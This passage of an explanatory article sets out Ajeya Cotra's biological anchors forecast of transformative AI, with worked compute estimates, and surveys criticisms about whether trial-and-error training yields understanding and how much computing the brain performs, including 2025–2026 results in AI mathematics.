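# Criticisms of the biological anchors forecast of transformative AI, and the replies

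## How the biological anchors forecast arrives at a date

Biological anchors is a method for forecasting the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, developed it in 2019 and 2020. She estimated how much computing it would take to train such an AI, using quantities from biology as reference points: how fast a human brain computes, how much information a genome holds, and how much computing all animal brains have done since neurons first appeared. She then estimated when somebody could pay for that much computing, and her median estimate was about 2050.

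Cotra posted the work as a draft on the forum LessWrong in September 2020. Epoch AI's later summary, *Grokking Bioanchors*, puts its length at over 200 pages with appendices. In her covering note, *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra called the estimates "very much in flux" and asked readers not to circulate the graphs separately, because Open Philanthropy had not adopted the conclusions. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, still ranks the draft as the landmark forecast of its period but says its headline date "no longer seems plausible".

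Open Philanthropy wanted a date to help it plan its work and spending, Cotra explained in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021). If transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, the organisation would put more money into AI risk and could plan around existing companies and techniques. If it was 40 to 80 years away, slower investments such as educating school students would look better. She defined transformative AI as AI that would make the world economy double every two and a half years, rather than about every 25 as it does now.

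In the 1990s Marvin Minsky, Ray Kurzweil and others also based forecasts on the brain. They estimated its computing power, followed the falling price of hardware, and expected human-level AI between 2010 and 2030, when a computer that powerful would cost $1,000 or $10,000. Cotra told Filan that these forecasts left out the large cost of finding the brain's program, which a fast enough computer would still need. Most of her draft concerns that cost.

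### Why training costs computation

In current AI, the search is done by training. A neural network is a program made up mostly of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The parameters start out random, so its first answers are random too. To train a network to tell dogs from cats in photographs, engineers run it on perhaps a million labelled pictures. After each one, a learning algorithm changes the parameters slightly to make the right answer more likely on similar pictures. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a lay summary from 2021, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, describes training as a brute-force alternative to programming. Nobody has to write instructions for recognising a dog, but the network needs a great many examples, and processing them costs money.

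Engineers measure this work in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. A typical network uses all its parameters on every example, so a network twice as large needs about twice as many FLOP per example. Larger networks also need more examples, so the total FLOP grows faster than the size of the network. The most expensive training run from 2019 that Cotra knew of produced AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the video game StarCraft. It took about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million.

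Cotra estimates when an AI project could first afford the computation to train a transformative model, a single network that would bring about the tenfold speed-up in growth once people had copied it and put it to work everywhere. She uses this date as a proxy for the arrival of transformative AI because, she told Filan, it is concrete enough to yield a median. Transformative AI could arrive sooner if a collection of specialised systems produced the speed-up together, or later if developers had the computing power but lacked the data or the training environments.

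### From a requirement to a year

The calculation sets a falling requirement against a rising supply. In order, the steps are these:

1. Estimate how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. The answer is a probability distribution, and it spans about 22 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).
2. Lower the requirement every year for algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the computation that a given level of performance needs. Cotra assumed that the requirement halves every two to three years and that the total improvement stops somewhere between one and five orders of magnitude.
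3. Estimate how much computation a dollar buys. Her spreadsheet starts at 4×10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2025 and doubles that every two and a half years, with a ceiling of 10^24.
4. Estimate the largest sum anyone will spend on a single training run. She assumed $1 billion in 2025, doubling every two years until it reaches 1 per cent of the output of the largest national economy, which itself grows by 3 per cent a year.
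5. Multiply the results of steps 3 and 4 to get the computation available in each year, and read off the probability that the requirement for that year is smaller.

The first step, estimating the computation required, involves most of the work and most of the uncertainty. Cotra treats the price of computation and the size of budgets each as a single curve. She found no single right comparison with biology for estimating the requirement, so she used six.

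### The six anchors

Each anchor is a hypothesis about which biological quantity best predicts the compute needed for training. The medians below come from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) and assume a model trained with 2020 methods. Each weight is Cotra's probability that the anchor describes the training run that would work with the least compute.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median, FLOP | Weight |
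|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as one human brain performs from birth to age 32, with an allowance for less efficient software | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network somewhat larger than the brain learns from attempts that last seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | A model computes as fast as that network but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and learns from attempts that last years | 3×10^33 | 10% |
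| Medium horizon | The short-horizon network learns from attempts that last hours or days | 3×10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | The short-horizon network learns from attempts that last months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all animal brains have performed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra assigns the last 10 per cent to the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. In that case, she assumes that transformative AI does not arrive this century.

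Two of the anchors count computation directly. For the lifetime anchor, a brain that performs 10^15 FLOP per second runs for a billion seconds, or 32 years, which comes to 10^24 FLOP. Cotra thought a machine would need about a thousand times more, or 10^27 FLOP, partly because the training text of the language model GPT-3 would take a person some 3,000 years to read. For the evolution anchor, she multiplied 10^16 seconds of animal history by 10^25 FLOP per second. She got the second figure by assuming that 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one had about the nervous system of a tiny worm.

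She then adjusted the low end of every distribution. If 10^23 FLOP, roughly the compute used to train AlphaStar, were enough for a transformative model, some company would presumably have built one already. So she set the probability of any requirement below 10^23 to zero and reduced the probability of requirements between 10^23 and 10^27, with smaller reductions at higher values. The adjustment removed about 30 per cent of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to 10^28. The short-horizon anchor lost about 10 per cent, and the others barely changed.

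Cotra regards the long-horizon anchor as a "naive default" that errs on the cautious side, because it assumes that researchers find no shortcut for teaching skills that play out over months. She thinks there is about an 80 per cent chance that this anchor, or one that requires less compute, would work with 2020 methods, and about a 90 per cent chance once she includes the evolution anchor. She set the weights of the four anchors that require the least compute individually, and they add up to 65 per cent. The long-horizon anchor therefore gets 15 per cent, which brings the total to 80, and the evolution anchor gets 10 per cent, which brings it to 90.

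### A worked case

For the three horizon anchors Cotra uses one formula:

Training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second, the time it needs to process what a person would take in during one second, such as three or four words of easy reading. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds the model must think in one training attempt before the attempt yields a useful learning signal. The part in brackets is the number of attempts. It depends on P, the number of parameters, through a scaling law, a formula researchers fit to the training records of existing models. Cotra's central value for the exponent α is 0.8, so a network ten times larger needs about six times as many attempts.

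Cotra's central value for F is 10^16 FLOP per second, ten times her central estimate for the human brain. Existing networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run, and a model that speaks and reacts at human speed would run between 0.1 and 10 times a second. A model using 10^16 FLOP per second would therefore have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. Cotra centred her distribution for the number of parameters on 3×10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain.

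Cotra found H, the length of a single attempt at the training task, the hardest value to estimate. She considered every value from one second to several years plausible, and divided that range into three equal parts on a logarithmic scale. Their medians were 32 seconds, 8.8 hours and about one year. Short values fit a model that learns mainly by predicting the next word, while long values fit one that must learn how to learn, a skill that could be selected for in evolution only over whole animal lifetimes.

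The short-horizon case then runs as follows. Cotra states the first two inputs, 10^16 FLOP per subjective second and 32 seconds per attempt. She prints no single figure for the number of attempts, but her median of about 10^31 FLOP implies two or three times 10^13 of them. With 2.2×10^13:

10^16 × 32 × 2.2×10^13 ≈ 7×10^30 FLOP

That is 10^31 to the nearest power of ten. The agreement is weak evidence that the number of attempts is reliable. Cotra sets the constant K at 1,700 in a smaller example, a model that learns new video games as quickly as a person. With 3×10^14 parameters, the same constant would require about 6×10^14 attempts and raise the short-horizon total to 2×10^32 FLOP. Her medians come from a program that combines whole probability distributions, so a hand calculation from the central values can differ from them by a factor of ten or more.

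The medium-horizon case assumes the same network but attempts a thousand times longer, with a median of 3×10^34 FLOP. At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, the figure Cotra uses for 2020 and calls optimistic, training would cost 3×10^17 dollars, or 300,000 trillion. Karnofsky reaches a similar order of cost, about a million trillion dollars, for training on attempts that last days to months, and remarks that this is enormously more than all the wealth in the world. If these estimates are right, it is unsurprising that nobody had trained a transformative model by 2020.

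Compound growth eventually makes the required computation affordable, as rough arithmetic with the inputs above shows. In 2025, a budget of $1 billion at 4×10^17 FLOP per dollar buys 4×10^26 FLOP. The medium-horizon median is 75 million times larger, a gap of about 26 doublings. Cheaper hardware contributes 0.4 of a doubling per year, growing budgets 0.5, and better algorithms between 0.33 and 0.5. At the combined rate of 1.2 to 1.4 doublings a year, the gap closes in 19 to 21 years, around 2045. On these assumptions, the exact date is a little later, because spending reaches its ceiling of 1 per cent of national output in the early 2040s and then grows only as fast as the economy.

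A tenfold error in the compute requirement is 3.3 doublings, which moves the forecast date by less than three years while budgets are still growing fast and by about four years once they have reached the ceiling. The anchors span 13 factors of ten, from 10^28 to 10^41. An error in a growth rate, by contrast, accumulates every year.

### The headline dates

Combining the six anchors with the three trends gives a probability for each year. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. Karnofsky rounds differently, giving more than 10 per cent by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2055 and about 80 per cent by 2100. The 2052 date is when the computation has an even chance of being affordable. Cotra guessed that the reasons to expect transformative AI before or after that date roughly cancelled out,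 and took 2050 as her median for its arrival. She found medians from 2040 to 2080 plausible. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, restates the original result as roughly 15 per cent by 2036 and a median of about 2050, then moves her own median to 2040.

The probability of transformative AI by 2100 stays near 80 per cent partly because Cotra reserves 10 per cent for the possibility that it requires more computation than the evolution anchor, and the model never counts that 10 per cent as arrival this century, however cheap computing gets. The evolution anchor, which Karnofsky considers very conservative, still gives about even odds by 2100.

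Cotra warned that the curve probably dates transformative AI too early over its first few years and too late more than 50 years out. In the first few years, the data, training environments and engineering may not be ready even if there is enough computing power, and there is little time to discover a route that needs less of it. More than 50 years out, researchers will probably have found some way to transformative AI other than scaling up the methods of 2020. She expected the forecast to be most useful between these two periods.

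Karnofsky thought the forecast was more likely to err on the conservative side overall, particularly in its treatment of attempt length. His own best guesses still stayed close to Cotra's because he preferred to be cautious in estimates of this kind. He also noted that the method chains together several very uncertain estimates and was too new to have had the scrutiny that climate models get, which could make the forecast wrong in either direction. His 2021 summary lists the main ways the forecast could be wrong.

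It could be too aggressive because:

- Trial-and-error training may never produce human reasoning, however large the model, without fundamentally new ideas.
- Computing power may not be what holds progress back. Developers also need researchers and experiments, and above all a way to give an AI a huge number of tries at tasks such as scientific work.

It could be too conservative because:

- Programmers might write some or all of the key abilities by hand and save much of the training.
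- Researchers might find far more efficient ways to train, for instance by training a system to learn.
- A growing AI market might produce many specialised systems that together automate science without one giant training run.
- AI that falls short of transformative might earn enough money, or improve hardware and software enough, to bring the decisive training run forward.
- The tasks that matter most might need only short, cheap training attempts.

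## Whether trial-and-error training can produce understanding

The biological anchors forecast assumes that some finite amount of training, with roughly the methods of 2020, would produce a transformative model. Many critics doubt this, arguing that a network that learns from examples picks up statistical patterns without understanding what they are about, so more computing power would only make it better at imitating thought. Karnofsky hears this argument more often than any other from people who think the forecast is too aggressive. According to Astral Codex Ten, the people who still expect transformative AI to arrive after the 2040s are mainly those who think the current approach will fail.

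### What the 80 and 90 per cent cover

Cotra gave an 80 per cent chance that the methods of 2020 would work with no more compute than the long-horizon anchor requires, and a 90 per cent chance that they would work with no more than the evolution anchor requires. In both cases she assumed that developers would have the data and training environments they need.

She thought the long-horizon estimate could be too low for two reasons. Training might get stuck at parameter settings that no small change improves, even if far better settings exist. Or it might succeed but need much more computation than she estimated, because the brain is more powerful than she thought or because the model needs far more practice. She found no strong reason to expect either. Simple training methods had already produced a wide range of useful behaviour, including fluent language. The models of 2020 were poor at picking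 up new skills quickly, but she thought their small size alone might explain this, since they fell between a bee's brain and a mouse's on her scale.

Cotra could see how someone might put the 80 per cent as low as one third, but not much lower. She thought a critic could defend a 25 per cent chance of failure for the evolution anchor, instead of her 10 per cent, but she did not see how anyone could defend 50 per cent. She estimated that training AlphaStar took less computation than one second of evolutionary history, which should have made AlphaStar about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals with neurons. Karnofsky adds that natural selection produced whatever is special about human reasoning, so a search on the same scale should be able to produce it again.

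The choice between these numbers greatly affects the date. Suppose a sceptic takes the lowest figures that Cotra considers defensible: one third for the long-horizon anchor or any anchor that needs less compute, and 75 per cent once the evolution anchor is included. With the rest of the forecast unchanged, the probability of transformative AI by 2100 falls from almost 80 per cent to a little over 50, and the median moves from 2052 to about the end of the century.

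### Words without a world

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, criticized GPT-3 in *MIT Technology Review* in August 2020, a month before Cotra posted her draft. They gave the model short stories to finish. In one, a thirsty person with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, cannot smell anything wrong with it, and drinks it. In GPT-3's continuation, the person dies. Marcus and Davis concluded that the model had learned how words go together but nothing about juice or poison. They argued that more data would make its prose more fluent but would not make it trustworthy.

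The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a more general argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what the speaker intends to convey with it. They argue that because text contains only the language, a system trained on text alone cannot learn this relation, however much text it gets.

Their illustration is an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns the statistics of their messages so well that it can cut the cable and impersonate one of them. Small talk goes smoothly. Then the other islander meets an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it has no useful answer.

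Bender and Koller's octopus story combines the claim that the octopus does not know what the words mean with the claim that it will fail when someone needs help with a new problem. Only the second claim matters for the forecast's date, because Cotra defined transformative AI by its effect on economic growth. A system that understood nothing, in Bender and Koller's sense, would still qualify if it did enough of the world's work.

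Bender and Koller's argument also applies only to learning from text. Developers now also train models on images and on the results of running programs or checking proofs, which connect symbols to something outside the text. Bender and Koller could accept that such a system learns some meaning without giving up their argument.

### The argument that learning a mind is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they have proved mathematically that learning human-like cognition from data is intractable, meaning that the time required grows so fast with the complexity of the situations involved that no realistic amount of computing could suffice. By their argument, any system built in the next few decades would be a "decoy". If the proof held, the 80 and 90 per cent figures would both be close to zero.

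The argument runs as follows:

1. Human cognition is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a human exists. Van Rooij and colleagues grant this to their opponents.
2. An imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, can draw samples from a distribution D. Each sample pairs a situation with something a human might do in it, and the samples contain no errors or bias.
3. Ingenia may use any learning method, present or future, to look for a program no longer than some limit K.
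4. The standard for success is very low. The method needs only a non-negligible chance of finding a program that chooses human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance would.
5. Computer scientists already know of an intractable problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies samples of inputs with yes-or-no answers and a promise that one of two things is true: either a short, efficient program predicts every answer, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to tell which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable.
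6. Suppose Ingenia had a fast method. One could run it on samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, test the resulting programs on fresh samples, and keep the best. If that program beat chance, a perfect program must exist; if it did not, none does. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts step 5.
7. Ingenia therefore has no fast method.

In symbols, the standard in step 4 is:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

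Here A is the program, s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s is the set of behaviours a human might show in s. The fraction is the success rate of choosing a behaviour at random. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n, the length of a situation's description, increases, but no faster than one over some fixed power of n.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that current AI systems are not the counterexample they appear to be, because these systems go wrong in exponentially many situations and loose testing hides the errors. They write that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is not testing it critically enough. Building the mind in pieces would not help either, because a fast way to build the pieces and join them would also be a fast way to build the whole.

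### Where the proof goes wrong

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that van Rooij and colleagues use the letter D for two different things. In step 2 it is the distribution of human behaviour. In step 6 it is whatever distribution Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, restricted only in that a computer must be able to sample from it efficiently. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on those other distributions, in which case the contradiction in step 6 doesn't arise. Van Rooij and colleagues prove only that no fast method can learn every distribution of this broad kind, which computer scientists have roughly known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984.

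Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in the proof with the labels in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and every step of the mathematics still works. The proof would then imply that no network can learn to classify those photographs, which networks have done since 2012. The same reasoning would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

He compares the mistake to one about SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. SAT is hard in general but easy when each condition involves only two terms, so one has to examine a particular case to show that it is hard. Human behaviour is full of structure. For example, a record of people's chess moves has to follow the rules of chess.

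Guerzhoy thinks the proof would be difficult to repair. A repair would have to define human behaviour precisely enough to prove theorems about it and account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. No method is best at everything, but one with the right bias can learn what a blind search could not, as image-recognition networks do with photographs. A defender might instead point to some unlearnable part of human behaviour, such as messages that people encrypt by hand with a secret key. Guerzhoy answers that failing to predict those messages would be unsurprising and of little interest.

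He claims only that nobody has proved that human-like AI cannot be learned, not that he has shown it can be. He makes a similar point about Bender and Koller. Whether a machine can learn to predict the physical world from data depends on its inductive bias and on what the world is like, so anyone arguing that it cannot needs evidence about the world, such as the history of physics.

His reply seems decisive against the proof as it stands. Even a repaired proof would be only loosely connected to the forecast, because it concerns reproducing human behaviour. A chess engine wins with moves that no human would choose. Van Rooij and colleagues, as cognitive scientists, are mainly concerned with AI as a model of the mind, but an AI that is useless for that purpose could still automate a great deal of research.

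### Is there a line between pattern recognition and understanding?

Karnofsky makes three replies to the wider objection. The first is that "true understanding" may just be very good pattern recognition. He writes that even when people seem to understand something, their reasoning usually breaks down in a sufficiently unfamiliar context, so understanding in the critics' sense is more an ideal than a description of what people do.

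Karnofsky presents this as an intuition about people. It does not show that humans and networks break down in the same way or equally soon. In June 2025, researchers at Apple published an experiment in which networks seemed to break down in a way that people would not.

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of working before they answer. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. The researchers used four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step, and a simulator checked every move. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so eight disks need 255 and ten need 1,023.

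On easy puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as the reasoning models or better. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain difficulty both kinds failed completely, and the reasoning models wrote less working as the puzzles approached that level, although they had room for more. Supplying the solution method in the prompt barely helped. That last result is the hardest to reconcile with Karnofsky's reply, since a person who is given the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi needs only patience to follow it.

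Critics soon found faults in the design. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen, who listed the AI model Claude Opus as a co-author, pointed out that the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of travellers and a three-person boat had no solution, yet the researchers had scored the models as failing them. He also argued that long solutions ran into the limit on how much a model could write. When he asked for a short program to print the moves instead, models wrote correct ones for 15 disks. Lawsen later said that he had written the paper partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes.

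Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran the tests more carefully in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), and their results partly supported both sides. When they removed the impossible river crossings, the models easily solved cases with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models still went wrong at around eight disks, even though they could work in stages, which eased the limit on length.

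The models of 2025 were weak at carrying out long, repetitive procedures by hand. People are not very reliable at writing out hundreds of moves either, and someone who needed the list for work would write a program, which the models could also do. The experiment found that models and people fail differently, but it did not find a kind of work that the models could not do.

### The record of predicted failures

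Karnofsky's second reply is that the critics have a poor record. He says they have not been able to define true reasoning precisely enough to predict which tasks would be hard for AI. One of his examples is Marcus's critique of GPT-3.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, took up that critique in 2022. He gave newer versions of GPT-3 the prompts Marcus had used to expose earlier models' mistakes, and many of the mistakes had gone. He predicted that larger models would continue to fix such errors. Marcus replied that a company can train a model on published examples, and that new failures are easy to find once the old ones disappear. Both could be right, but a list of failures that always needs replacing gives forecasters a poor guide to what AI will be unable to do in ten years.

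Alexander also bet a reader called Vitor that AI would overcome a weakness Marcus had stressed. AI systems could draw the objects in a description but often mixed up which object went with which. In June 2022 they agreed on five prompts, one of which asked for a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. An AI would get ten attempts at each prompt, and Alexander would win if, by June 2025, at least one picture was right in every detail for at least three of the five prompts.

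He claimed victory after three months, using pictures from Google's Imagen. Readers objected that the pictures showed robots where the prompts asked for people, and he withdrew the claim. In July 2025 he declared that he had won because OpenAI's GPT-4o had drawn the scenes correctly. The bet is good evidence because both sides fixed the terms in advance. But GPT-4o differed from the 2022 systems in more than size. It generated images in a different way, inside a model that also handled language, so the result does not show that size alone solved the problem.

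Eliezer Yudkowsky thought Cotra's dates were too late, but he too wrongly expected scaled-up GPT models to level off.

Mathematics is a harder test than pictures of ravens, because a new proof cannot simply be copied from the training data. AI has progressed very quickly in mathematics. In December 2025, it was still news when a model solved one open problem. *The Decoder*'s *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* includes the mathematician Johannes Schmitt's description of a solution that drew on an unexpected area of algebraic geometry. In July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, AFP reported. OpenAI solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem in September and released 706 significant results at once in October, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved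 math's most famous problem*.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. Alpöge wrote the proof in about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), members of the Lean community compiled all 175,187 files, confirmed that the theorem matched the original hypothesis, and found no unproven assumptions. Several independent checking programs gave the same result. Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that another team has since cut the proof to some 76,000 lines and found it correct.

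Hardly anyone expected this so soon. Understanding AI notes that professional-level forecasters had given a 10 per cent chance that anyone, including AI, would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of this one.

By some definitions, Claude may not understand the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that it helped produce. However, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports the Fields medallist James Maynard's observation that no human yet fully understands it either. The proof is still correct. It is the clearest case so far of a system doing first-rate intellectual work while whether it understands that work remains an open question, and it largely refutes the claim that networks can only recombine what they have seen into plausible text.

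Success in mathematics is weaker evidence about other kinds of work. A proof checker gives a model immediate, error-free feedback on whether a step is valid, and few jobs offer anything similar. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the same models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

### If a breakthrough is missing

In his third reply, Karnofsky accepts that present methods may lack something fundamental. He argues that the forecast would be too aggressive only if researchers could not find the missing idea in the decades before the forecast date. Even moderate progress brings money and talent into the field, and if one weakness holds back everything else, many people will work on it.

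Reasoning models are an example. In 2020, language models could not work through a problem at length before answering, but OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, could. Whether that counts as a breakthrough or a refinement matters little here, because it took four of the thirty years between Cotra's 2020 report and her median date for transformative AI.

The two best-known critics of language models inside AI research think the field has spent too much on them, but they do not expect the missing pieces to take very long either. In a 2015 talk, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), put even odds on human-level AI by 2040. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, said in 2024 that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade. These estimates give little support to a date later than Cotra's.

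LeCun's best-known technical argument is that a language model's errors compound. The model writes one token, or word fragment, at a time. If each token has an independent probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model never recovers, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is one in a thousand, an answer of a thousand tokens stays correct only 37 per cent of the time.

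LeCun's formula assumes that a model never recovers from an error, and the Riemann proof shows how much depends on that assumption. At one uncorrected error per million lines, a proof of 17 million lines would be sound about once in 24 million attempts. The proof was sound because Lean rejects faulty steps and the model can try again. The formula still describes a real danger in work where nothing catches mistakes.

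He also objects that text contains too little information about the physical world. He wants systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict what will happen next, including the effects of their own actions, and he left Meta at the end of 2025 to build them. If he is right, AI will do worst in surroundings unlike its training data, especially physical ones. Success in mathematics cannot settle whether he is right, because mathematical problems come with their rules fully stated.

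In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton called language models a dead end because they learn to imitate what people say and then stop learning. Animals keep learning throughout their lives by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting. A deployed language model usually keeps the parameters it had when training ended, and it retains what it learns on the job only as long as the conversation or its notes last. This limits how useful it can become, as it would for a new employee who forgot everything each evening.

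How serious this is depends on how well written records can replace memory. Techno-Science reports that Alpöge and Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis for about six weeks, and that Claude's share of the work grew over that time. That is long by the standards of earlier models. The evaluator METR tracks the length of software tasks that AI can complete, which has also kept growing. But a Lean library preserves every established result in exact form, while a sales manager's knowledge of her customers is much harder to write down.

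Research judgement, the ability to choose which problem to attack and which approach to try, may matter most for the forecast, because AI without it could speed up science only as fast as people could direct it. Anthropic's August 2026 account of an attempt that preceded the Riemann proof bears on whether AI has this judgement. Staff had simply asked Claude to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it produced a new related result and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

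A human mathematician, Alpöge, directed the successful attempt. He chose to build on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Stepanov's method relied on a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps and says that it "far outpaced me" near the end.

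Mathematicians have only begun to ask how original the AI's contribution was. In the Hindustan Times article *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford says that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis used mostly familiar ideas, combined in ways that people had lacked the courage or foresight to try. The full proof looked completely different to him at first glance. According to Alpöge, though, a person still chose the approach.

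## Brains, genomes and evolution as measures of the computing needed

If training can produce a transformative model, the date it arrives depends on how much computation the training takes. Cotra estimated that amount from biology. Five of her six anchors start from an estimate of how fast the human brain computes, and the sixth, the evolution anchor, applies the same kind of estimate to much smaller animals.

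In the three horizon anchors, an error in the brain estimate produces a larger error in the estimate of training compute. A network that performs ten times as many FLOP per second uses ten times as much compute on each attempt. It also has about ten times as many parameters, so it needs about six times as many attempts. Total training compute therefore rises about sixtyfold, which makes the forecast date five to seven years later.

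### The brain's computing rate

The estimate comes from Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith, then Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts. He concluded that it is more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. He considered estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible, and thought there was less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 is needed.

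He puts most weight on estimating the computation needed to model the brain's parts. Neurons send each other brief electrical pulses, called spikes, across junctions called synapses. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each receives 0.1 to 2 spikes a second, for a total of 10^13 to 2×10^15 arrivals a second. If a computer can reproduce the useful effect of each arrival with one FLOP, 10^15 FLOP per second is about enough. At 100 FLOP per arrival, the total could reach 10^17 FLOP per second.

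Carlsmith also estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina and the visual cortex, whose work machines can partly do. He trusts this method less, because the retina may not be typical of the brain and nobody is sure of everything the visual cortex does.

Another method uses physics to set an upper limit on the brain's computation. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3×10^-21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7×10^21 bits a second. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can do the equivalent of at most about 10^22 FLOP per second. Carlsmith does not think the argument is conclusive, but he considers it unlikely that matching the brain would require more computation than such limits allow.

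He is a philosopher by training and warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. His estimate also leaves out memory and data transfer speed, either of which can limit a computer's performance.

Researchers still use his number. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) defers to it, while noting that the timing of signals and the chemistry around a neuron can affect what the neuron computes. The paper doesn't test the figure, so it provides only weak support. Other estimates are higher. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, cites a collection of estimates by the research group AI Impacts with a median of 10^18.

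Some of the disagreement comes from counting different things. One estimate in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) is 9×10^16 to 1.7×10^18 FLOP per second, but it assumes that every neuron fires at its maximum rate, 1,000 to 2,000 times a second. At one firing a second, the same model gives roughly 10^14 to 10^15. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) reads Carlsmith's range as 10^15 to 10^21, which puts Cotra's figure at the bottom. But Carlsmith thinks the requirement is unlikely to exceed 10^21, and 10^15 is in the middle of the range he finds plausible.

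### Computation inside dendrites

A neuron receives spikes through branching fibres called dendrites. If dendrites also do some computing, one FLOP per spike may be far too little. Astral Codex Ten raises this possibility but suggests that Carlsmith's range is broad enough to cover it.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, give figures that show how much the computing needed could depend on how closely a machine must model neurons. A very simple model of one neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP per second, or about 10^14 for the brain's 10^11 neurons. An electrically realistic model takes 1.2 million per neuron, or about 10^17 for the brain. Models that divide the neuron into many compartments take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as that, or about 10^20 to 10^21 for the brain. If a machine needed the most detailed version, the short-horizon anchor would require about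 as much computation as the evolution anchor.

However, doing what a neuron does probably takes much less computing than simulating the neuron. Sandberg argues against very high estimates by pointing to speech recognition, which graphics processors already did fairly well in 2016. By one estimate, such a processor had only a hundred-billionth of the brain's computing power, but transcribing speech is surely a larger share of the brain's work. Machines have since done much harder tasks without imitating dendrites. The computing needed could still be a hundred times Carlsmith's central figure, but a million times that figure is hard to reconcile with what machines can do.

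### Slow, noisy and wasteful brains

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, thinks a machine could match a person with much less computation than the brain uses. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue with earlier forecasters, gives three reasons.

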